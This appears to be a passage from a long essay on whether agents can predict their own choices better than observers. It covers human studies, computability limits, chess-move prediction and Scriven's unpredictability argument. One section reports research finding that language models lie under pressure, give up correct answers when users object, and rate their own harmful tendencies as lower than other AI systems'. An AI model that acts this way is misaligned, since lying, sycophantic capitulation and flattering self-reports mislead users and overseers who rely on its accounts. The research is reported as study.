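
Even where the men's answers met his standard, taking them at face value gave poor predictions. If we treat a "yes" about work as a probability of 1 and a "no" as 0, their average Brier score is about 0.26. An observer who knew only that 70% of the men would be working, and predicted 0.7 for each, would score 0.21. An observer who heard each man's answer, and predicted 0.80 for a yes and 0.42 for a no, would score 0.18. The answers helped the observer, but the men had to round a probability to a yes or a no in the survey.

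Manski proposed asking people for the probability itself. In his example, they would then answer 0.51 and the researcher would forecast the total correctly. Survey researchers rarely did this at the time because they doubted that people could answer sensibly, but Manski (2004) reports that economists have done it increasingly since the early 1990s. In *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes*, Das, Dominitz and van Soest extend his limits to questions with several ordered answers and apply them to households' forecasts of their income.

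Asking for probabilities doesn't remove the uncertainty about z, so an observer who hears about the flu on the morning of the sale may still predict better than the person did a month earlier.

### Couples, friends and parents

The observers in the daffodil study knew nothing about the individuals they were predicting. In 1999, Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross published a study with observers who knew their subjects well. They asked university students how long their current dating relationships would last, and asked the students' roommates and parents the same question. The researchers gave the roommates and parents no information about the couple, so they had to rely on what they had seen for themselves and what the student had told them.

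The students were more optimistic and confident than their roommates and parents, but their forecasts tended to be less accurate. They had focused on the strengths of their relationships. Yet when MacDonald and Ross asked everyone to rate the quality of the relationship, the students' ratings tended to be better than the observers' at predicting whether it would last. So the students had better evidence than their roommates and parents but used it less well when making forecasts. A roommate who wanted to predict whether the couple would stay together would have done better to ask how happy the student was than how long the student thought the relationship would last.

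The study is an imperfect test of self-prediction because either partner can end a relationship. A student could be right that they would never leave and still be wrong about how long the relationship would last, because of something they didn't know about their partner.

In 2010, the psychologist Simine Vazire studied which traits people judge better in themselves and which they judge better in others. The 165 participants rated their own personalities, and each was also rated by four friends and up to four strangers who had just met them. The participants then took tests that measured how they behaved or performed. Their own ratings were the most accurate for traits related to anxiety and self-esteem, while their friends' ratings were the most accurate for traits related to intelligence and creativity. For traits such as talkativeness, the participants, friends and strangers were about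 equally accurate.

Vazire had predicted this pattern. Anxiety is hard to see from outside, so the person who feels it has an advantage in judging it. People care a lot about being intelligent, so they find it hard to judge their own intelligence fairly. Talkativeness is easy for everyone to see, and few people feel strongly about it.

Privileged access to feelings could explain the results, but having more observations might explain them too, since a person has been present every time they were anxious and a friend has seen only a few of those times. The friends and strangers in her study also had different amounts of experience with the person, yet the strangers did as well as anyone on talkativeness. More observations therefore seem to help much more with some traits than with others.

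Vazire and Matthias Mehl had come closer to testing predictions of acts, rather than ratings of traits, in 2008. They asked people and those close to them how often the person did various everyday things, such as talking on the phone. The person then carried a device that recorded short samples of sound for four days. Those close to the person were as accurate as the person. The two sets of ratings often contained different information, so an observer who knew both could be more accurate than with either set alone.

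### Imagining oneself in the choice

People often predict others by imagining themselves in the same position. This fails if they would also mispredict their own behavior in that position. Leaf Van Boven, David Dunning and George Loewenstein studied an example in 2000 using the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once you own it. In a typical experiment, some people get a coffee mug and state the lowest price at which they would sell it. Others, without a mug, state how much they would pay for one. The owners usually ask for more than the buyers will pay.

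In the first two of five studies, owners and buyers both overestimated how similar the other group's valuation of an item was to their own. Two further studies showed that this error could cost people money in a market. In the last study, people also mispredicted how much they themselves would value the item in the other role, which likely explains the error.

Suppose a man without a mug is buying one for a friend, and wants to offer the lowest price that the owner will accept. He imagines that he would sell the mug for $4 if he owned it, when he would really want $6. He therefore offers $4 to an owner who also wants $6, and she refuses. Nothing about the mug or the terms of sale is hidden from him, and nobody knows his tastes better, but an observer who had watched a dozen people sell their mugs would have predicted his selling price more accurately than he did.

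The size of this mistake depends on the size of the endowment effect, which varies. In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found no significant gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs after giving participants training and paid practice rounds. Under those conditions, a buyer who assumed that owning the mug would not change how much they valued it would have been about right.

### Giving both sides the same record

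An experimenter can't give a roommate everything a student remembers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, let researchers come much closer. Researchers can record how one model answers thousands of questions and train a second model on the record.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. It used several models that are now long out of date, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers asked each model to predict some feature of an answer it would give, without first giving the answer. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", and was asked for the second character of its response, it should answer "u". They trained each model on up to 30,000 such examples from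 its own behaviour, trained other models on the same examples, and then tested them all on new sets of questions.

Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, still below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself.

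Binder and colleagues also changed how GPT-4o behaved by training it on a different model's answers, without giving it any examples of predicting its new behaviour. Its predictions then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A larger store of past observations does not easily explain this, because the model had learned to predict only its old behaviour. They suggest that a model may work out internally what it would answer and then identify the feature it was asked to predict.

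The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Before the training, the models did little or no better than always guessing the most common answer. Even after it, they couldn't reliably predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time.

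In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Mahowald and Hu pointed out that a model might predict itself better than a very different model can simply because it resembles itself more, without any special access to its own workings. A fair test therefore needs an observer that is almost identical to the agent.

The researchers tested 21 models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The models compared pairs of sentences in which usually only one was grammatical. The researchers measured which sentence each model was more likely to produce, then asked it which was better, and checked whether its answers matched its own tendencies more closely than those of a nearly identical model. They found no advantage in predicting oneself beyond what similarity between models would explain. This weakens the conclusion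 of *Looking Inward* without refuting it, because these models had no training in predicting themselves and the task was quite different. Similarity also doesn't obviously explain why GPT-4o's predictions about itself changed along with its behaviour.

A second paper, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), proposes a stricter definition of introspection. A model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The definition responds to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which counts an accurate self-report as introspection if the internal state helped to cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues object that someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer and reports a fever would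 count as introspecting under this earlier definition.

In one experiment, four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own "temperature" was high or low. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Other models that saw the same request and sentence judged the temperature just as well. But none of the models did better than chance, so the experiment is better evidence that they couldn't detect their temperature than that self-reports never have an advantage.

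The results from 2026 are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict it better than explanations by models from different families do, even when those models are stronger. This might be due to privileged access, but models from different families are also less similar to the model being predicted, so the twin objection applies here too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models in the earlier experiments predict themselves better because they have access to the concepts they have learned, but it denies that this shows any awareness of their own processing.

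*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats the design of *Looking Inward* with a more practical task, in which models predict how changes to a question would affect their answers. It trains two small models on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicts the other as well as the other predicts itself, which suggests that both learned what they needed from the training data.

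Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *Strangers to Themselves*, covering twelve model configurations and nine kinds of behaviour, including lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how often each model did these things in different situations, and how well various predictors could tell which situations would produce more of the behaviour. The figures are average correlations between predicted and actual rates.

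| What the predictor received | The model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when the same model predicted AI systems in general |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 for an outside model with the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when the same model predicted AI systems in general |

Of these experiments, the comparison in the second row comes closest to full symmetry, and the outside model did better. It may have been better at reading records. But Blandfort and Pawar also found that models predicted themselves from their own records no better than they predicted other models from those models' records. A model with useful access to its own tendencies should have predicted itself better, because it could have used that access in addition to its record.

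Like the Cornell students, the models predicted better behaviour from themselves than from others. When a high rate meant harmful behaviour, they gave lower figures for themselves than for AI systems in general, by 0.15 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Newer and more capable models were better at predicting how AI systems behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some predictions of the recorded behaviour, but it also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

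## How much computing does a prediction need?

The observers in the housing studies had enough facts to work out a decider's weights, but too little computing power to do it.

An observer with full symmetry has nothing left to find out about the situation or the agent. It only has to work out what the facts imply, but that can take longer than the agent needs to choose.

### Knowing the rules without knowing the move

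A grandmaster and a beginner look at the same chessboard. Both know the rules and can see every piece, and the beginner knows that the grandmaster wants to win. The best moves can be deduced from the rules and the position alone, but the beginner can't predict the grandmaster's next move.

Philosophers call an agent logically omniscient if it knows everything that follows from what it knows. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) observes that most formal theories of knowledge describe agents this way, although no real person comes close. He gives the example of chess, where a person can know the rules without knowing whether White can force a win.

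*Belief and Incompleteness* illustrates the mistake with two computer programs that are about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules. It does, so the first concludes that the second must also know whether White has a forced win. The second thinks this over and agrees, and they decide there is no reason to play. But no foreseeable computer could search the whole game to find the answer, so both programs are wrong about what the second one knows.

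Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, proposed a more realistic model, in which an agent starts with some beliefs and derives some of their consequences but not necessarily all. An observer then has to know which consequences the agent will derive, and even a strong observer can get this wrong. For example, a grandmaster who assumes that a beginner has seen a checkmate will predict the wrong move if the beginner has overlooked it.

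An observer can also describe a choice exactly without knowing what it is. Aaronson gives a similar example from mathematics. In 2011, the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1. "The first prime larger than that" describes exactly one number, and anyone could write a program certain to print it eventually, but nobody would say that we know this number. Aaronson suggests that the difference is speed, because there is a fast method for writing out the digits of the known prime, but nobody has proved that any method for finding the next one is fast. "The move this program will choose" is the same kind of description for an observer who has the program but hasn't run it.

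Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 faster than they can find the prime factors of 1,591. Similarly, a beginner may see why a grandmaster's move is strong as soon as it is played, but that doesn't mean the beginner could have predicted it.

### Why no method can predict every program

Even with unlimited time, an observer can't always work out what an agent will do by following its decision procedure to the end, because some procedures never end and no general method can tell which ones. This is the halting problem, which goes back to work the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1937.

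The proof starts by supposing that there is a perfect forecaster, H, which always correctly predicts whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. We can then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input. D uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text. If H predicts that it would stop, D loops forever. If H predicts that it wouldn't, D stops.

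When D is run on its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such forecaster can exist.

The undecidability of the halting problem does not show that there is any single program that nobody can predict. A given program either stops or runs forever on a given input, so if one observer always says "stops" and another always says "runs forever", one of them is right. Neither has a method that works for every program, but an observer doesn't need such a method to predict a single agent. Software tools can already prove that certain routines in Microsoft Windows will always finish.

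The halting problem also assumes unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats forever. An observer could in principle wait to see which happens. But a machine with a million on-off switches has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so the wait could be far longer than the age of the universe.

### Deciding before a deadline

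Real agents also have deadlines. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) considers a dog that must fight unless it decides in time to flee. He treats an agent as a "decider", a program that receives a question and answers yes or no. He assumes that a computer can in principle simulate the laws of physics, so he intends his argument to cover dogs and people as well as machines.

If no answer by the deadline counts as a no, an observer can predict every decision by running the decider's program until then. Predicting decisions sooner is harder. Lloyd uses a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns introduced in 1965 to prove what is now called the time hierarchy theorem. The theorem implies that computers can solve more problems if they have enough extra time. Its modern form implies that a computer can solve some yes-or-no problems in about T × log T steps but not in substantially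 fewer than T, where T depends on the size of the problem.

We can see how the proof applies to deciders by imagining an endless table that shows the answer each decider gives to each question by the deadline. Its first few entries might be as follows.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Decider 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
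| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Decider 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The diagonal from the top left is yes, no, no, yes. Suppose a forecaster could work out any entry in the table before the deadline. We could then build a new decider that uses the forecaster to find the diagonal entry for each question it is given and gives the opposite answer. It would answer no, yes, yes, no to the first four questions.

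Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the new decider would also meet the deadline and must have its own row in the table. But it disagrees with Decider 1 on question 1, Decider 2 on question 2, and so on, so it would have to disagree with itself on the question with the same number as its own row. That is impossible, so no forecaster can work out every entry by the deadline.

Lloyd concludes that any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decider takes to make them. He shows that this is also true when a decider predicts its own decisions. "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself," he writes. He thinks this explains why people feel free even if physical laws determine everything they do.

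### How much does Lloyd's argument rule out?

Lloyd also says that anyone predicting our decisions must do at least as much computation as we do "on average". But his proof shows only that every general method is too slow for some decisions, and those decisions might be very rare.

The argument also has little bearing on an observer who only has to predict one agent. Lloyd himself gives an example. He and his wife used to have lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe called Josie's. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that he might order anything, and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order, because she remembered his past orders and didn't need to simulate his deliberations.

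The theorem is also about the number of steps a prediction takes, not the time. Suppose an agent makes a decision in a trillion steps, at a billion steps per second, which takes about 17 minutes. If an observer needs ten times as many steps to simulate the agent, but its computer is a thousand times faster, it will have the answer in 10 seconds. Lloyd accepts that a computer might one day simulate a person's brain quickly enough to predict a decision before the person makes it, which he thinks the person would find demoralising.

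None of this helps the agent foresee its choice better than an observer can. If the decision takes a trillion steps and has no shortcut, the agent can't know the result after half a trillion either. It learns its choice only when it finishes deciding. An observer who starts the same program at the same time on an equally fast machine will learn it slightly later, because simulating a program takes some extra work.

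### Processes without shortcuts

A decision procedure with no shortcuts would be a stronger obstacle to prediction. Many physical processes have shortcuts. For example, astronomers can use Kepler's laws to predict the orbit of a gas planet without tracking each gas molecule. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that the only way to find its state after a million steps is to work through every step.

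Wolfram studied this with cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step, every cell gets a new value that depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives a new value for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

Some of these rules have obvious shortcuts. Under rule 128, a cell becomes 1 only if it and both of its neighbours are 1, so a block of 1,001 ones surrounded by zeros loses one cell from each end at every step. We can predict that it will vanish at step 501 without working through the first 500. Rule 110, by contrast, can carry out any computation that a computer can if it is given a suitable starting row, so researchers regard it as irreducible.

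Wolfram strongly suspected that human brains are irreducible too, but he didn't prove it. Krumm and Müller (2021) say in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that he didn't define irreducibility exactly either. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed that a process is irreducible if any efficient program for finding its state at step n must essentially find all its earlier states first. Krumm and Müller say it isn't clear how many processes meet this definition.

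Even if brains are irreducible, an observer with a faster computer can still work out a person's choice before the person makes it. Krumm and Müller imagine a cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts and sometimes chooses one because he remembers his late wife. Overnight, researchers use an enormous machine to scan his apartment and everything in it, including his brain, and start simulating it all. They don't know how long the simulation will take. They can show him what he is about to cook if it finishes before breakfast, but otherwise they can only show him that the machine worked out what he has already eaten.

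Krumm and Müller argue that the timing of a forecast is irrelevant to whether John has free will. But timing is crucial for prediction, because a forecast that arrives after breakfast is useless, even if it shows that the researchers had all the necessary facts.

Krumm and Müller focus more on whether the computer had to represent John's thoughts about his wife to predict the omelette correctly. They conjecture that any machine that can reproduce every program's results must usually go through something like each program's own steps, however long it takes. They tried several ways of making this conjecture precise but couldn't settle it.

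If they are right and John is typical, this would limit Newell's idea that an observer can predict an agent without thinking in the same way. An observer can predict the sum of a column of numbers without adding them in the same order as the agent, but to predict John's choice of breakfast exactly, the observer might have to run a computation very like John's own thinking.

### Loading a van

The amount of computing a prediction needs also depends on the observer's method. Suppose an agent has 40 items and a van that can't carry them all. The agent knows each item's weight and value and wants the most valuable load the van can carry. Each item is either in or out, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations.

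If the agent checks a billion combinations per second, it needs about 18 minutes to check them all. An observer who knows the same weights and values and uses the same method will need just as long. If the observer's computer is a thousand times faster, the observer can predict the load in about a second, long before the agent has chosen it.

The observer could also do this with a more efficient method. It divides the items into two groups of 20, each with about a million possible combinations, and lists the combinations in each group. It sorts the second list by weight and records the most valuable combination up to each weight. For each combination in the first list, it then looks up the most valuable one from the second list that still fits in the van with it. This takes roughly 44 million steps instead of 1.1 trillion, so the observer could finish in a twentieth of a second on a computer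 no faster than the agent's.

If every item weighs a whole number of kilograms and the van can carry 1,000 kg, the observer can use an even faster method. The observer considers the items one at a time and keeps a table of the most valuable load found so far for each weight limit from 1 to 1,000 kg. Each item requires about 1,000 comparisons, so the calculation takes about 40,000 steps.

At a billion steps per second, these methods take the following times.

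| Method | 40 items | 60 items |
|---|---|---|
| Check every combination | 18 minutes | 37 years |
| Divide the items into two groups | 0.04 seconds | About a minute |
| Keep a table for each weight limit | 0.00004 seconds | 0.00006 seconds |

Checking every combination takes twice as long for each item added, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Computer scientists call this exponential growth and distinguish it from polynomial growth, in which the time rises in line with a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Aaronson thinks this distinction is more useful to philosophers than small differences in speed, which depend too much on current technology.

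If the observer had to weigh everything to the nearest microgram, the table method would take longer than checking every combination, because the table would need a trillion entries.

These savings don't contradict Lloyd's result, because the observer's method works for loading vans but wouldn't predict every possible decider. If instead the agent knows the fast method and the observer doesn't, the van will leave about 18 minutes before the observer can work out what is in it.

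An observer who uses a different method from the agent's can also predict the wrong load. If two loads are equally valuable, the agent might take the first one it finds, and the observer might have found the other. The agent might also run out of time. If it has to leave after ten minutes, it will have checked only about 55% of the combinations and will take the best load it has found so far. If the best load is equally likely to be anywhere in the agent's list, an observer who always predicts the best load will be wrong about 45% of the time. To do better, the observer needs to know the order in which the agent checks the combinations and when it will stop.

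### When prediction is cheaper than choice

An observer can sometimes predict an agent's choice without solving the agent's problem. If the same 40 items are available every Monday, an agent might spend 18 minutes each week working out the same load. An observer who wrote down the first week's load can look it up in an instant. Lloyd's wife predicted his lunch order in much the same way, from what he had ordered before.

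A record like this becomes less useful when the situation keeps changing. If each of the 40 items may or may not be at the depot on a given day, there are over a trillion possible selections, and ten years of daily records would cover at most 3,653 of them.

Aaronson imagines a table listing every conversation someone could have, up to a generous limit of 10^20 bits, and what the person would do next after each one. The table would be finite, so a very simple program could use it to reproduce the person's behaviour. The theory of what computers can compute doesn't rule this out, but the table would be far too big to fit in the observable universe.

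A rough rule can cover new situations without such a large table. The observer of the van could rank the items by value per kilogram and predict that the agent will take the highest-ranked ones that fit. With 40 items, this takes a few hundred steps. It often gets most of the load right, but it can fail badly. Suppose a smaller van can carry 10 kg, and the agent can choose from a 6 kg item worth 9 and two 5 kg items worth 7 and 6.5. The 6 kg item has the highest value per kilogram and nothing else fits with it, so the observer would predict that the agent will take it alone. But the two 5 kg items are worth 13.5 together, so the agent will take those instead.

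The observer can also predict in less detail. In the BART study, McFadden's model predicted the total number of riders much better than it predicted individual riders. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested a similar idea on Wolfram's 256 rules. They replaced each block of neighbouring cells with a single cell that kept only some of the block's information, then looked for a new rule that correctly predicted how these larger cells would change.

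They found such a rule for 240 of the 256. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if we divide the cells into groups of three, label each group 1 if all three cells are 1 and 0 otherwise, and check the labels every third step, they follow the simple rule 128. So we can predict what happens to large blocks of ones without following every cell.

This doesn't make all 240 rules easy to predict, because the new rule can be as complicated as the original. No one has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, either. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and the simple forecast they found for it was trivial. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so they could predict that this pattern won't appear after the starting row.

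They also describe a more useful case, in which each cell contains a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The system as a whole is irreducible, but the digits alone are easy to predict. Similarly, it could be practically impossible to predict what a commuter will think about on the way to the station, but easy to predict that they will take the train.

### Predicting the winner without knowing the moves

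Sometimes an observer can predict the result of an agent's choices more confidently than the choices themselves. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, played much better than the people who programmed it. They couldn't work out its moves in their heads, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would often succeed.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a story about a person much more intelligent than himself. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains that Deep Blue's moves are hard to predict because anyone who always knew them in advance could play just as well by making the same moves.

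The limit on predicting a stronger chess player's moves applies only to someone working without a computer, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes. An observer with a copy of Deep Blue and a fast enough machine could predict its every move. Even unaided, an observer can predict some of a stronger player's moves, such as an obvious recapture. If the observer can predict 40% of them and each prediction is independent, the chance of predicting 40 in a row is about 1 in 10^16, but the observer can still be almost certain who will win.

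Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. In each position, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to play much better, so your confidence in the result depends on more than those predictions.

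If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should suspect that its search found something you missed, and expect to do worse. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably just a mistake, and you should expect to do better.

This kind of uncertainty disappears in very simple games. In noughts and crosses, for example, most adults can work out the best moves, so even a far more intelligent opponent can't surprise them with a better one.

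### Predicting people's chess moves

Predicting a person's chess move is a different problem from finding the best move, because people make mistakes. In 2020, researchers introduced Maia, a set of neural networks trained on people's online games. Each network learned to predict the moves of players at a particular level. Its 2024 successor, Maia-2, used a single network for all levels.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues introduced Maia-3 in *Chessformer* (2026). They tested it on 884,049 positions from games on the website Lichess and compared it with earlier models, including Allie, which another team had published in 2025.

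| Model | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, searching ahead | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

These results are impressive because a typical position has dozens of legal moves and Maia-3 doesn't search through possible continuations. The version in the table has 79 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. A version with only 5 million predicted 55.4% of the moves, so a small model can achieve most of the larger one's accuracy. The test left out the first ten moves of each game, which models can easily memorise, and all moves after either player's clock first fell below 30 seconds.

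A strong chess program can also help predict people's moves without any knowledge of how they think. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* describes a model whose only inputs are a program's estimate of how good each possible move is and a few numbers describing the player's skill. The model has no information about where the pieces are. Like McFadden's model of commuters, it assigns higher probabilities to options with higher utility.

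Earlier moves can also help by giving the observer information about the player, even though they add almost nothing to what a perfect player needs to know. Monroe and colleagues point out that people form plans and reveal weaknesses during a game. *Otter* (2026) reports a model that predicted 47.61% of moves from the position alone. The full version, which also used the game's history and the players' clocks, predicted 55.23%.

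The chess clock is useful because it limits how much computing the player can do. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical models and gave only one information about time. That model predicted 56.19% of moves, and the other predicted 55.46%. When players had less than 5% of their starting time left, the models predicted 59.05% and 56.61%, and the gap grew to about 2.4 percentage points.

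The difference was clearer in the players' mistakes. People blundered on 11.6% of moves when they were this short of time. The model with clock data as an input blundered on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. When the researchers gave the first model the same positions but changed the clock input to show plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0%. A model without clock data predicts too few blunders by people in a hurry, as would an observer who doesn't know that the van has to leave after ten minutes.

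Dziwniel and Lu also trained a larger model and compared it with Maia-3 on games from May 2026. Under conditions like those of Maia-3's own tests, their model predicted 57.88% of moves and Maia-3 predicted 57.46%. When they included fast games and moves made under time pressure, their model predicted 56.79% and Maia-3 predicted 55.45%. Maia-3 had not trained on such moves, which gave their model an advantage in the second comparison.

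Further training on a particular player's games has improved chess models' predictions only modestly. According to *Matilda* (2026), earlier researchers raised Maia's accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points this way, but they needed at least 5,000 games per player, and the training was ineffective with about 1,000. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that similar training improved Maia-2's average accuracy by only 0.5%. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from a model of similar players and can adapt to a new player after about 20 games.

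*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which introduced Maia4All, argues that even a gain of 2.5 percentage points is significant, because amateurs' moves can't be predicted perfectly. The same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position, just as the commuter has only a 73% chance of taking the train on any given morning. This variation limits the accuracy of every forecast, including the player's own, and more computing power can't raise the limit. How close players would come to that limit when predicting their own moves is unknown, because the Lichess records include the moves they made but not the moves they expected to make.

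## What happens when the agent can work out the prediction?

Maia-3 predicted the moves of chess players who couldn't see its predictions. A player who ran the program during a game would see the predicted move and could play a different one just to prove the prediction wrong. A more accurate program would do no better, because the player could contradict its predictions just as easily.

Few chess players would give up a good move just to prove a prediction wrong, but the philosopher Michael Scriven was interested in agents who would. He called an agent contrapredictive if its strongest wish is to do something other than what an observer predicts. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), he argued that an observer sometimes can't make a well-founded and correct prediction about such an agent, even if the observer keeps the prediction secret and no matter how much it knows.

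An agent can work out a prediction without being told it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer refuses to cover a driver for collisions because of his terrible record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another accident, so he drives more carefully and proves the insurer wrong. In the case that mattered most to Scriven, the observer gives no sign of having made a prediction, and the agent works it out from the same facts that the observer used.

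### Scriven's proof

Let I be all the information the observer uses to make its prediction, including any general laws about behaviour. Scriven assumes three things about the agent.

1. It chooses rationally among at least two acts, and would do any of them if it decided to.
2. It gains more from surprising the observer than it could lose by doing its worst act instead of its best.
3. It knows that the observer is relying on I, and can work out anything I implies about its choice before it has to choose.

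Scriven writes the second condition as u > max ūᵢ − min ūᵢ, where ūᵢ is the utility of act i if the observer has predicted it and u is what the agent gains by doing something unpredicted. In the umbrella example, when the chance of rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella behind is worth 7 to the agent and carrying it is worth 6. Suppose surprising the observer is worth another 2.

| The observer predicts | Utility of leaving | Utility of carrying | What the agent does |
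|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 7 | 8 | Carries it |
| Carry | 9 | 6 | Leaves it |

The proof then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that I is true and implies that the agent will do a particular act, A.
2. The observer reasons correctly from I, so it predicts A.
3. The agent knows I and can work out what it implies, so it knows that the observer predicts A.
4. Surprising the observer is worth more to the agent than any difference between the acts, so every other act is now better for it than A.
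5. The agent is rational and able to do another act, so it doesn't do A.
6. But I is true and implies that the agent does A, which is a contradiction.

So either I contains something false, or it doesn't imply that the agent will do any particular act. The observer may still guess correctly, but it has no good reason to be confident.

If the observer allows for all this and predicts the opposite act, the agent can follow that reasoning too, and will defy whatever prediction the observer finally settles on. A second observer who knows what the first one predicts could do better, unless the agent wants to surprise them both. Scriven points out that the number of observers an agent can be sure of surprising is at most one less than the number of acts it can choose from. If the only choices are "leave" and "carry", and one observer predicts each, one of them will be right.

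Some people object that if an observer knew everything about a person, the person would have to do what the observer predicted. Scriven answers with an experiment in which someone repeatedly guesses aloud whether a subject will turn his head left or right, and the subject always does the opposite. Each guess has a 1/2 chance of matching what an observer with complete knowledge would have said, so after ten rounds the chance that none of them matched is 1 in 1,024. This shows that a person can respond to "left" by turning right and to "right" by turning left. Scriven admits that this is "a fairly trivial feat", but the proof requires no other kind of freedom.

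### Can both sides finish calculating?

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden assumption in the proof, that both the observer and the agent have enough computing power. The observer needs enough to finish its prediction, because its failure is interesting only if no better observer could have succeeded. Otherwise, its computer may just have been too slow. The agent needs enough to reproduce that prediction before it chooses, or it won't know which act to avoid.

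The agent's calculation includes working out what the observer will predict, and the observer has to predict the result of that calculation. So the computing power each needs depends on the other. Scriven took for granted that they could both have enough computing power to finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise.

Two diagrams illustrate this. The vertical axis shows the observer's computing power, and the horizontal axis shows the agent's. In the first diagram, the premise is true, and at every point in an area at the upper right, both have enough computing power to finish. In the second, the premise is false, and at every point at least one of them runs out before finishing.

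Two invented rules show how this could happen. Under the first, each side needs half as many steps as the other can do, plus 1,000. Under the second, each needs 1,000 more steps than the other can do.

| Observer's steps | Agent's steps | Who finishes under the first rule | Who finishes under the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither | Neither |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | The observer | The observer |
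| 3,000 | 5,000 | The agent | The agent |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | Both | Neither |

If only the observer finishes working out the prediction, the prediction succeeds, because the agent can't find out which choice to avoid. If the observer doesn't finish, it can only guess. Scriven needs a case like the bottom row under the first rule, where both finish and the prediction is still false.

Lewis and Richardson found no reason to believe that such a case is possible. They thought Scriven's own argument was a good reason to doubt it, since it would mean that an observer with perfect knowledge and reasoning could finish its calculation and get the wrong answer. The second rule also seems closer to the truth, because the first requires each side to have a shortcut through the other's calculation, and simulating a program usually takes more work than running it.

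An observer and an agent can't each have more computing power than the other, so the observer can't have enough to predict the agent while the agent has enough to defy the observer. People can easily accept the premise that both are possible at once by accident, because each is plausible separately. For any agent, there could be an observer with enough computing power to predict it, and for any observer, there could be an agent with enough to defy it.

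Scriven could instead imagine an agent with unlimited time, which puts off its choice until it has either reproduced the prediction or found that the observer can't finish. No finite amount of computing would be enough to predict this agent. Lewis and Richardson reply that if the agent can have unlimited time, so can the observer. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. The premise can therefore be false only if both calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson say is impossible even in principle.

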